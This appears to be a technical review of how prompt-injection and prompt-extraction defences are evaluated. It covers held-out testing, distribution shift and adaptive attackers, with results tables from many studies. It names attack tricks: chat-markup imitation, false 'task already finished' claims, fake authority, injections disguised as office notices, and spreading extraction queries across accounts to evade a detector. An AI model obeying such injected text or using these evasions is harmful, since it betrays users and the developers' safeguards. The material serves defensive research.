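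The human-written attacks are the most independent of these tests, but probably also the weakest. When OpenAI compared human attackers with GPT-Red on an older model, GPT-5.1, people succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. The human attacks were also fixed texts, written before GPT-5.6 existed. GPT-Red's attacks are less independent because GPT-5.6 had trained on other attacks from GPT-Red. None of the reported tests used attacks that were as strong as GPT-Red's and came from a source that had no part in the training.

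For direct injections, the tests are closer to the training. Five of the six tests use attacks from automated attackers, mostly ones OpenAI had trained. On attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, GPT-5.6 was 95.9% robust, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had no training against such attackers. This large improvement is on a technique that OpenAI knew about and trained against. Wallace and colleagues do not report leaving any of these five categories out of GPT-5.6's training.

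The sixth test is Tensor Trust, which comes from outside OpenAI but has been public for years. Toyer, who led the work on it, is also a lead author of the GPT-Red paper. OpenAI's training tasks include guarding a secret PIN, much as Tensor Trust players guarded an access code. Nothing in the paper suggests that OpenAI trained on the benchmark's attacks, but the model was trained on a very similar task, so Tensor Trust only partly tests how it handles unfamiliar situations.

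The 0.05% appears to come from environments that OpenAI held out, so it isn't a score on memorised attacks, but it is still the failure rate against one attacker at one moment. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other. Each time the defender learned to stop a strategy, the attacker's success rate dropped, and the attacker then switched to another strategy. Later versions of the attacker were also better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the defender. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 trained on the finished GPT-Red's attacks. Because the defender trained last, a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would probably succeed more than 0.05% of the time.

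An attacker can also become too narrow to give a useful score. In early experiments with a single defender, OpenAI's attackers often converged on one small class of attacks. A defender trained on these could reach a very low ASR while remaining vulnerable to all others. Wallace and colleagues reduced this problem by training GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. Attacks that an early version found against one model often failed on others, which is good evidence of variety, although all of GPT-Red's attacks come from one model and one training process.

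### What tuning is good for

Developers should still tune defences on known attacks rather than leave a known hole open to keep a test set clean. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses an automated attacker to find ways into its browser agent, so that it can fix them before criminals use them.

Software engineers have a similar practice called regression testing, in which they keep a test for each bug they fix and rerun it after every later change. System prompts need this at least as much as ordinary code, because a new sentence that stops one attack may let an old attack through. A regression suite can also justify a firm rule, such as never releasing a prompt that lets through an attack the developer had already stopped. The logs that Mend.io offers to auditors could be good evidence that a company finds and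 repairs failures.

A developer who keeps working until every attack in the suite fails will always score 100%. Rules that stop a whole technique and rules that merely describe fifty attacks can both reach that score, so it can't be used to tell them apart. A failed regression test is informative because it reveals a hole, whereas a pass confirms that the known holes are still closed but gives no estimate of how many others there are.

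### Keeping the test out of the loop

The simplest remedy is a single-use test. Before starting work, the developer removes any wrappers from the attacks, groups the attacks into families and sets some whole families aside. The developer tests the finished prompt on these once and publishes the result. If a disappointing result leads the developer to rewrite the prompt, those attacks join the regression suite and the next score needs new ones. This prevents both overfitting and lucky selection, but it uses up attacks quickly. Automated attackers such as GPT-Red make fresh attacks much easier to produce, though only of the kinds they can find.

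With a sealed test set, somebody else holds the attacks, runs them and returns only a score. The developer can't read the attacks but can still learn from repeated scores, so the holder has to limit what each test reveals. Under Blum and Hardt's method, the holder announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a fixed margin. Under Dwork and colleagues' method, the holder compares results on the tuning data and the sealed data, and reveals noisy information about the sealed data only when the two differ noticeably. Both methods let developers test many more versions of a defence on the same set. Their guarantees apply to new attacks from the same source as the sealed ones, but a real attacker can use attacks from other sources.

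Sealing the attacks is also difficult when the target is a commercial application, because the holder must send them to the product and the vendor can record them. After one test, the vendor may have a complete copy. MEGA Security locks its pool of attacks with a public fingerprint, which lets others check that nobody has altered the attacks but not that nobody has read them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding bad test items. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that most of the political requests in one benchmark were borderline, and they could do so only because the requests had been published.

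A tester can reduce the damage from leaks by rotating the attacks, which means replacing some or all of them at intervals. The tester can publish the retired attacks, so that researchers can check their quality and developers can use them for regression tests. Rotation makes scores harder to compare over time, because one batch may be easier than the next. If a developer rewrites a prompt and its ASR falls from 5% in spring to 3% in autumn, the tester should run the spring version on the autumn attacks before crediting the rewrite.

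Outside testers can help even without a secret test set, because they bring attacks that the developer did not think of and have no stake in the wording of the prompt. How independent they are depends on the terms of the test. A vendor who commissions five tests and publishes only the best result makes the same mistake as a developer who picks the luckiest of twenty prompts. The vendor can prevent this by naming the tester and the exact version of the prompt before the test begins, and by committing to publish whatever the result.

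## How far scores fall on attacks from another source

Outside testers' attacks usually differ from the developer's, even if the testers know nothing about the defence. The attacks may appear in longer documents, pursue other goals or imitate another kind of message. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it later receives. Here the term refers to attacks that come from another source and that nobody has revised in response to the defence. An attacker who adapts to the defence can lower the score further.

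A random split can't reveal how far scores fall on attacks from another source. Suppose a developer pools attacks from a game, an email competition and a list of templates, tunes a system prompt on a random 80% of them and tests it on the rest. Both parts will contain attacks from all three sources. If most of the game's players tried to obtain an access code, a rule about access codes will help on the test attacks too, and the score won't show how the prompt would do against attacks from a fourth source.

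### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity measured how much a random split overstates attack detectors' scores. Fomin pooled 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts. About 47% were malicious, including jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract secrets, and the rest were ordinary emails, questions and instructions. The detectors were simple classifiers whose input was a language model's internal activity as it processed each text.

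Fomin first tested the detectors in the usual way, dividing the pool at random into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which means training a detector on every dataset but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

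With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the AUC was 0.996 on random splits and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. This means the detector ranked a harmless text above an attack in about one pair in 250 in the first test and one in 11 in the second. The AUC was also high (0.997) on the official test sets that come with six of the datasets, because their texts come from the same sources as the training texts. Across four models, the gap between random splits and left-out datasets ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

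Leaving a dataset out of the detector's training reduced accuracy on some datasets much more than on others. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed collection of attacks and harmless texts, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another dataset. False alarms on harmless texts also increased. The detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it had not.

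One possible reason is that the detectors learned to recognise datasets. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless texts, so a text's source often reveals whether it is an attack, as the wrappers did in the CASCADE corpus. Fomin then looked for dataset shortcuts, which are features that help a detector only because of the particular datasets it trained on. Of the 50 features with the most weight in the Llama detector, 28% lost more than half of that weight when some dataset was missing. For the detector on Google's Gemma-3-27B, the share was 44%. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off, and other plausible choices give 14% to 56% for the Llama detector.

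Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight and penalising the detector for encoding the source of a text. None came close to closing the gap, and the best gave an improvement of only 0.7 points. Deleting the information that identified datasets made the detector worse by 1.75 points, while deleting the same amount of random information made almost no difference. So the detector probably uses some of the same information to recognise datasets and attacks. Removing the 14 shortcuts that the Llama analysis had found changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

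Part of the fall in AUC may come from pooling the scores. A different detector scores each held-out dataset, and if the detectors' scales differ, the combined ranking will be worse even if each detector ranks its own texts well. The drops in accuracy on single datasets don't depend on pooling, and some are large. The test is too lenient in one respect, because a similar dataset may remain in the training data. Detectors recognised 71.1% of the harmful requests in two related datasets when one was held out at a time, but 44.6% when both were.

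These results are for detectors, not system prompts. A classifier with thousands of adjustable weights can pick up accidental details, such as the layout of an email, much more easily than a paragraph of instructions can, so the 8 to 16 points don't estimate how far a system prompt's score would fall. But the method is easy to apply to prompts. A developer with five attack collections can tune a prompt on four and test it on the fifth.

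Some detectors score well in such tests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a system prompt. Its developers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the missing family with no false alarms. However, the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same pool. A detector could get the same result by learning to recognize that pool and flagging everything else. The Enron emails show why a test needs harmless texts from a new source as well as new attacks.

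### The same defence on several benchmarks

Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested existing defences on many benchmarks in *PIArena*. Only one of these defences, PromptArmor, works by prompting. It shares its name with the company behind FrontierBreach, and it asks a model to find injected instructions in a document and remove them before the application reads it. The table compares its ASR with those of two trained detectors, DataSentinel and Meta's PromptGuard.

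| Benchmark | No defence | PromptArmor | DataSentinel | PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (office-type tasks) | 42% | 6% | 32% | 22% |
| AgentDyn (more open-ended tasks) | 40% | 1% | 39% | 28% |
| WASP (web pages) | 37% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Open-Prompt-Injection (text tasks) | 44% | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| SEP (everyday questions) | 72% | 69% | 29% | 0% |

PromptArmor stops six-sevenths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed on AgentDojo but none on WASP, so a vendor and a critic could each cite a benchmark that supports their view. On WASP, the agent also completed as many of its tasks with PromptArmor as without it, so the defence may not have removed anything. The 1% result on AgentDyn is less impressive than it looks, because the agent completed only 6% of user tasks, down from 56%.

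DataSentinel stopped every attack in Open-Prompt-Injection, where PromptArmor does badly, but almost none in AgentDyn. Four of DataSentinel's five creators had also helped to build Open-Prompt-Injection, so that benchmark is hardly an independent source of attacks for testing it.

The rows differ in their agent models as well as their attacks. Geng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but the much smaller Qwen3-4B on Open-Prompt-Injection and SEP. PromptArmor relies on a model to detect the injection, so if Qwen3-4B also did the detection, its weakness could explain much of the difference. The rule for counting a success also changed between benchmarks.

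Other results from the same study avoid these problems because only the user's task and documents change, while the model, the judge and the kind of attack stay the same. On SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, PromptArmor reduced the ASR from 97% to 60%, and PromptGuard reduced it to zero. On GovReport, where the task is to summarise government reports more than twenty times as long as those passages, the ASR was 89% with no defence, 89% with PromptArmor and 83% with PromptGuard. A developer who tested either defence only on short passages would have learned little about how it handles long reports.

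The best comparison for defences that consist of wording is in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested two common forms of prompt hardening. Spotlighting marks off the text an agent retrieves, and sandwiching, as used here, repeats the user's task after that text. The test used the same 420 pairs of user tasks and injected tasks from AgentDojo throughout, so only the style of attack changed.

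On Qwen3-4B, a plain injected instruction to ignore earlier instructions had an ASR of 25% with no defence, 17% with spotlighting and 11% with sandwiching. ChatInject, which imitates the markup that separates speakers in a chat, had an ASR of 46% with no defence, 46% with spotlighting and 17% with sandwiching. Spotlighting had lost nearly all its benefit, while sandwiching still stopped more than half of the attacks that would have succeeded. Which attack spotlighting works better against depends on the model, however. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the ASR of ChatInject from 30% to 19% but made almost no difference against the plain instruction.

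### When more attacks made a weaker defence

He and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested whether it helps to tune the defence on more attacks. They used two programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, that train a model to write injections by rewarding it when one works. Both attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks from AgentDyn. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

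He and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to resist PISmith's attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's. They tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attack methods not used in training, and counted the tasks hijacked under whichever method did best. The copy trained on PISmith's attacks did worse, with 19 tasks hijacked against 11, even though PISmith's collection was larger. They repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and with a second training method, supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to act as it would have without the injection. PISmith's collection was also larger in these comparisons.

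| Model and training method | Hijacks after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacks after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

He and colleagues think the attacking models got stuck reusing the same tricks. Once a model finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep collecting rewards by using it on other tasks. Both programs encourage variety but measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their model met this measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A defender trained on thousands of such attacks, like one trained against OpenAI's early attackers, may learn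 to resist only a few tricks.

To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a model describe the strategy behind each attacker's successful attacks, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. A second model graded how well the list explained ChatInject's attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, the grade for RL-Hammer's list levelled off early at about 0.2, and the grade for PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the first two rounds. The team then built its own attacker, which earns an extra reward for a successful attack that the existing list does not explain. The grade for this attacker's list reached about 0.6.

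Training on this attacker's attacks also produced the best defences in all four set-ups. Qwen3-4B lost 8 of the 40 tasks after training on them with reinforcement learning. The attacker had collected 8,299 attacks, more than either of the other two, so a large collection does no harm in itself. The result fits the idea that variety matters, but the attackers also differed in how they sampled tasks and how many attacks they collected.

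The evidence that more attacks can make a defence worse is weaker than "three of four set-ups" suggests. Three of the four differences are only one or two tasks, and on Llama-3.1-8B the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks). The fourth difference, 19 to 11, is large, but chance would produce a gap at least that big about one time in ten if the two results were independent. It is safer to conclude that 2,850 extra attacks brought no visible benefit.

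The test also isn't a pure case of distribution shift. Two of the three attack methods revise their attacks after each failure, and AgentDyn extends AgentDojo and shares some of its tools. He and colleagues picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks could already hijack the undefended Qwen3-4B on them, so the rates don't estimate ordinary risk. They acknowledge that nobody has checked the grading model against human judgement, and that narrow coverage may not be the only cause of the gap.

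He and colleagues changed the models, not their prompts, but a hardening loop could easily have the same problem. If most of the successful attacks a developer reads contain a claim that the task is finished, the developer will write a rule about finished tasks, whether there are fifty such attacks or seven thousand.

### Hardened prompts against unfamiliar attacks

Few published studies tune a system prompt on one collection of attacks and then test it on attacks from an unrelated source. Jawad and Brunel's shields did well on four attack sets that the search had not used, though some of those sets shared techniques with the tuning attacks. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a test. Its prompt tells a model to detect injections, such as a line asking for full marks, in student essays that another model will grade.

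Liu and colleagues evolved attack prompts and detection prompts against each other. A model rewrote the attacks to raise the grade and escape detection, then rewrote the detection prompt to catch the most effective attacks. This process used only 50 essays, all written by GPT. They then tested the detection prompt on real submissions from a course at National Taiwan University, 143 with injections and 100 without. The prompt caught 20 percentage points more of the attacks than the best previous method, but correctly cleared 2 points fewer of the honest essays.

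This is good evidence that tuning against machine-written attacks can help against human ones, but the comparison may overstate the tuned prompt's advantage. All 143 submissions had earned full marks undetected by the course's defence, and one of the rival methods was a hand-written prompt from the same course. If that prompt was the defence the students had beaten, the test consisted of attacks selected because they had beaten one of the rivals. The attacks in tuning and testing also shared the same goal, a better grade, so we don't know how well such a prompt would handle an attack with another aim.

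### Overfitting, harder attacks or a different judge

A hardened prompt may do worse on new attacks because it overfitted, because the new attacks are harder for any prompt to stop, or because a different judge counts more answers as successes. To check for overfitting, the developer can run an untuned prompt on both sets of attacks, using the same model, and compare how much each prompt's attack success rate (ASR) rises. In the invented example below, the tuned prompt's ASR rises from 4% to 20% in every case.

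| What changed | Untuned prompt, old → new attacks | Tuned prompt, old → new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The tuning had overfitted | 40% → 40% | 4% → 20% |
| The new attacks are harder | 40% → 80% | 4% → 20% |
| The new judge raises false alarms | 40% → 50% | 4% → 20% |

In the first case, the new attacks are no harder for the untuned prompt to resist, so the tuned prompt has lost some of its advantage. In the second, the new attacks multiply the odds of success by six against both prompts, and the untuned prompt loses more points than the tuned one.

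In the third case, the attacks are as successful as before, but the new judge counts one failed attack in six as a success. Out of 100 attacks, 60 fail against the untuned prompt and 96 fail against the tuned one, so the judge wrongly counts 10 successes against the first and 16 against the second. The tuned prompt therefore appears to get worse by more than the untuned one, as it would if it had overfitted. The developer should first score the saved answers to both sets of attacks with the same judge, and check a sample from each by hand in case the judge is less accurate on one set.

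Developers should publish all four rates, not only the difference between the drops. In the second case, the untuned prompt lost 40 points and the tuned one lost 16, which suggests no overfitting. But the tuned prompt used to let through a tenth as many attacks as the untuned one, and now it lets through a quarter as many. Its advantage grew in percentage points but shrank as a ratio, and which comparison matters more depends on the reader.

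The "no defence" column in the PIArena table is a rough baseline. From AgentDojo to SEP, PromptArmor's ASR rose by 63 points, while the undefended ASR rose by 30. Harder attacks alone would probably not explain the difference between these increases, but the change of model might, so the figures do not prove overfitting.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten detectors of harmful requests on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while that of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points. If the new prompts were just harder for every detector, we would expect the two drops to be more alike. Young suspects that some detectors had trained on the public prompts. The new prompts, many of which present a harmful request as research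 or business, may also exploit a particular weakness of Qwen3Guard. A small drop doesn't by itself show that a detector is good, because one that does badly on both sets will have a small drop too.

The share of harmless prompts also fell, from about 40% of the public prompts to 10 of the 145 new ones. A detector that catches 20% of attacks and passes 98% of harmless prompts in both sets would score about 51% on the public prompts and 25% on the new ones. This change in mix can't be the main reason for Qwen3Guard's fall, because its overall figures imply that it caught at least about 84% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

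Sometimes the new set tests a different skill. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from Protect AI had an F1 score of 1.000 on one benchmark and 0.000 on another. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct. The detector is meant to recognise prompt injections, but the second benchmark consists of plain harmful and harmless requests. In Fomin's tests, the same detector flagged every attempt to extract a password and none of the harmful requests. *GuardNet* treats the difference in scores as evidence that the detector had memorised public data, but the detector may not have been built for the second benchmark.

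The original prompt is a poor untuned baseline if the developer collected the old attacks because they had broken it. Its ASR will probably be lower on new attacks, so the tuned prompt will seem overfitted by comparison. A better baseline is a standard paragraph of security rules that was not used to choose the attacks and whose author had not read them.

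## How far scores fall when the attacker adapts

Attacks from another source may be ones that a defence wasn't designed for, but nobody wrote them to beat it, as a real attacker can. An attacker who gets a refusal can read it, guess what triggered it and try something else, so the attacks that a system prompt faces depend partly on the prompt. A score on fixed attacks can therefore be out of date as soon as somebody starts probing the prompt.

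An adaptive test also measures a different quantity from a static one. A static ASR is an average over the attacks in a corpus. An adaptive attacker needs only one attack that works, so an adaptive test estimates the success rate of the best attack that a given attacker can find with a given amount of effort. Results from two adaptive tests are comparable only if the attackers had similar skill, knowledge and resources, and researchers disagree about how much of each a test attacker should have.

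### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates how it generates candidates. The loop repeats until an attack works or the budget runs out.

They used four kinds of attacker, which differ mainly in how they propose attacks and revise their approach. A gradient-based attacker uses the target model's internal values to calculate which changes to the text would help, so it normally needs a copy of that model. A reinforcement-learning attacker, like GPT-Red, is a language model that learns from rewards for successful attacks. A search attacker keeps a pool of attacks and has a model rewrite the best ones. The fourth kind was human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

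The scoring step affects how fast an attacker improves. An attacker learns little from a bare refusal, but a filter's confidence score shows whether the last rewording came closer to getting through. Nasr and colleagues gave their search attacker the confidence scores of the filters it was trying to beat. Most outsiders would not have those scores.

### Twelve defences under attack

Three of the twelve defences tested consist of wording added to the prompt. Two of these, spotlighting and sandwiching, had attack success rates (ASRs) as low as 1% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but the search attacker raised the ASR above 95% for both. Competition participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. The third, RPO, did no better against jailbreaks, even though its developers tuned its wording on generated attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker reached an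 ASR of 98% against it, and the gradient-based attacker reached 96%.

Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without these defences. One attack on sandwiching presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Sandwiching repeats the user's task, which is little help against this attack because the malicious action already looks like part of that task.

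The other nine defences train the model, filter its input or output, or run a hidden check:

| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text | 96% ASR, up from 2% on fixed attacks |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Success in every case |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% ASR |
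| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters that look for attacks | Above 90% ASR for each |
| PIGuard | A filter of the same general type | 71% ASR |
| DataSentinel | Tests whether a text distracts a model from a secret task | Success in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's task and compares its actions | 76% ASR, or 95% for an attacker who knew the defence |

Many of the attacks that got past the filters looked like routine office notices, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop many real notices. Keeping the MELON defence secret would have prevented only about a fifth of the successful attacks against it, since an attacker that knew nothing about it still succeeded 76% of the time.

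On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search attacker succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors, counted as a group, succeeded in every case. This is good evidence that automated search misses weaknesses, but it doesn't show that a typical person does better than the program.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures do not rank the defences, because they mostly followed each defence's original test and chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work. RPO's 98% comes from tests with harmful requests and MELON's 76% from tests of agent hijacking, so the gap between them is no reason to prefer MELON.

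### More attempts, or better ones?

An adaptive attacker also gets more attempts than a fixed attack does, and repetition alone can raise an ASR a great deal. To measure how much adaptation adds, a tester has to give both the same number of attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports such a comparison as part of a benchmark published at the machine learning conference ICML.

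The benchmark has 21 scenarios, such as guarding a password or handling reviews of a submitted paper. An attacking model gets up to 15 rounds to make a defending model break a rule. The attacker can read all the earlier replies, but the defender starts each round with no memory of the earlier ones. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

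| Defender | ASR after 1 round | ASR within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The attack success rate was still rising at round 15, when the contests stopped because of cost. Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher 15-round figures in their conference abstract, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers had 15 attempts in each contest. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker without that history won none of 36. So in these scenarios the attacker succeeded by learning from the replies rather than by repetition alone.

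The rise from about zero to between 8% and 17% is partly due to the experiment's design. Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios during development so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, and scenarios chosen without that aim might show a smaller rise. The defender's lack of memory also helped the attacker. In another experiment, letting the defender remember the conversation reduced the ASR from 57% to 31%. Resetting the defender is therefore appropriate when testing a public chatbot, where anyone can start again, but too harsh for an application that tracks its users.

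Jain and colleagues also tested a form of prompt hardening against their adaptive attacker, which few studies have done. They added one paragraph telling the defender to trust the main task description over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the ASR fell from 41% to 26%. In two scenarios where the attacker faked authority, its wins fell from 23 of 90 contests to none. In the password scenario, the attacker won 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

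This is more encouraging for prompt hardening than the results of Nasr and colleagues. A sentence aimed at a particular weakness can hold for fifteen rounds against an attacker who reads every reply, though it may not hold for several hundred. The password result did not change, which shows that a rule about one weakness can leave another unaffected.

### An attacker with six revisions

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker much less help than Nasr and colleagues gave theirs. The attacker plants text in something an agent will read, such as a bill or a hotel review. The only feedback is how many of the agents that read the text did what the attacker wanted, and the attacker isn't told which defence is in place. A language model uses a ranked list of earlier attempts to suggest why they failed and write a new one, six times in all.

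The table compares this attacker with AgentDojo's standard hand-written attack. The agent is GPT-4o mini, an old and easily hijacked model. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder not to obey retrieved text | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
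| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

PIGuard has a perfect score on the fixed attack, but AutoDojo's attack success rate against it reached 26.0% after two revisions. The rate then rose more slowly, to 28.0% after six revisions and 30.8% after twelve.

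In five of the eleven rows, AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack. The difference was larger on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, where AutoDojo succeeded 34.7% of the time and the fixed attack 50.4%. Ma and colleagues give two reasons. The fixed attack is a blunt command, which works better than subtle text when there is no defence to catch it. They also required AutoDojo to return a newly written attack, even if one of the existing attacks it started from had done better. A real attacker would use whichever worked better. An adaptive ASR can therefore understate the risk, and a tester should also run the fixed attacks and keep the higher ASR for each target.

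The two wording-based defences scored poorly even against the fixed attack, so their scores had little room to fall. Spotlighting reduced that attack's ASR only from 58.6% to 51.7%, although Nasr and colleagues had seen rates as low as 1% with the same defence and benchmark. The choice of model may explain much of the difference. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have got a nearly perfect score. AutoDojo's ASR on that model was only 1.8%.

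The results also depend on what users ask for. AutoDojo got past PIGuard in 17% of cases when the user told the agent exactly what to do, and in 54% when the user let a document determine the action, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The 54% is a rough figure because it comes from only four user tasks. Even so, a benchmark made up mostly of precise requests would probably overstate how well a filter works.

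CaMeL and ROPE held up because they restrict where the details of an action, such as the account number in a payment, may come from, rather than trying to recognise attacks. OWASP recommends this kind of control outside the model, but Nasr and colleagues tested no defence of this type. With CaMeL, the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as without it. ROPE reduced task completion much less, but Ma also led the work on ROPE, so an outside test would be more convincing.

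### Comparing fixed and adaptive scores

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B. For each defence, they recorded the highest attack success rate of any fixed attack and the highest of six adaptive ones. The average across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. The gap on Llama-3.1-8B was 11.5 points, so the average for the two models was 15.8 points.

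The comparison used different cases for the two kinds of attack, 420 for the fixed attacks and 40 for the adaptive ones. Running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have cost too much, so He and colleagues chose 40 that were easy to hijack, as in their other study. Some of the 20-point rise on Qwen3-4B therefore comes from easier targets.

The undefended model's highest ASR rose from 46.2% with fixed attacks to 57.5% with adaptive ones, which gives a rough idea of how much stronger the adaptive attacks were even with no defence to adapt to. Relative to these baselines, the seven defences stopped on average just over half of the successes of the strongest fixed attack and about a quarter of those of the strongest adaptive one. The defences therefore lost much of their value against adaptive attacks, though less than the raw ASRs suggest.

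The two wording-based defences performed very differently, which the averages don't show. With 200 attempts per task, the strongest adaptive attacker hijacked 23 of the 40 tasks with no defence, 21 with spotlighting and 11 with sandwiching. Sandwiching therefore prevented about half of the hijacks, but the search attacker of Nasr and colleagues, on which He and colleagues based this one, had beaten it more than 95% of the time on tasks from the same benchmark. The models differed, and according to Ma and colleagues, the earlier attacker also had advice from human experts and could see the agent's reasoning.

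An "adaptive" attack can also be weak. The six attackers' success rates against spotlighting on Qwen3-4B ranged from 12.5% to 52.5%. A vendor who ran only the weakest could truthfully report that the defence had withstood an adaptive attack 87.5% of the time. A similar problem arose in image recognition research, where a 2020 study cited by Ma and colleagues broke thirteen defences that had already been through adaptive tests.

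### A detector that watches for repeated attempts

Nearly all these tests involve hijacking agents or obtaining harmful answers. For prompt extraction, *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports that AdvGuard resists attackers who adapt. AdvGuard checks each query by itself. It also links similar queries within a session and blocks the session if the links resemble the pattern of an extraction attempt. An attacker who keeps rewording one request therefore becomes easier to spot.

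AdvGuard's developers placed it in front of four small models and ran two automated extraction methods, PLeak and LeakAgent. The attacks recovered the exact prompt 73% to 95% of the time with no defence, 22% to 93% with a sandwich defence, and 0% to 1% with AdvGuard. PromptKeeper, an older defence that replaces answers it suspects of leaking, did equally well by this measure. But exact recovery is a strict test, and in AdvGuard's worst case the average overlap in wording between the answers and the real prompts was still 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

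These results are good evidence that AdvGuard works against the two attack programs, but much weaker evidence that it would work against a person who knows how it operates. The developers ran both programs as released, with default settings. The programs can react to refusals, but nobody had redesigned them to exploit AdvGuard, and Nasr and colleagues criticise testing defences this way. An attacker could take the obvious step of spreading queries over several accounts, because AdvGuard links queries only within a session. Its developers exclude this from their threat model and argue that it would force the attacker to send more queries, but they did not measure how many more.

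An attacker who avoided the links would face only the check on single queries. That check caught at least 95% of extraction queries in one of the developers' tests, but only 69% in another.

### How strong should the test attacker be?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power. They want to know whether a defence can be broken, regardless of the resources needed. In their view, a defence that can be broken by running a cluster of processors for a day isn't secure in the way that good encryption is.

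Many developers do not face an adaptive attacker. Greedy Coordinate Gradient takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to produce one short string, and a commercial application could notice and block such traffic. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions the view that layers of imperfect protection may be secure enough in practice. That view is surely right for a recipe bot with nothing secret in its prompt.

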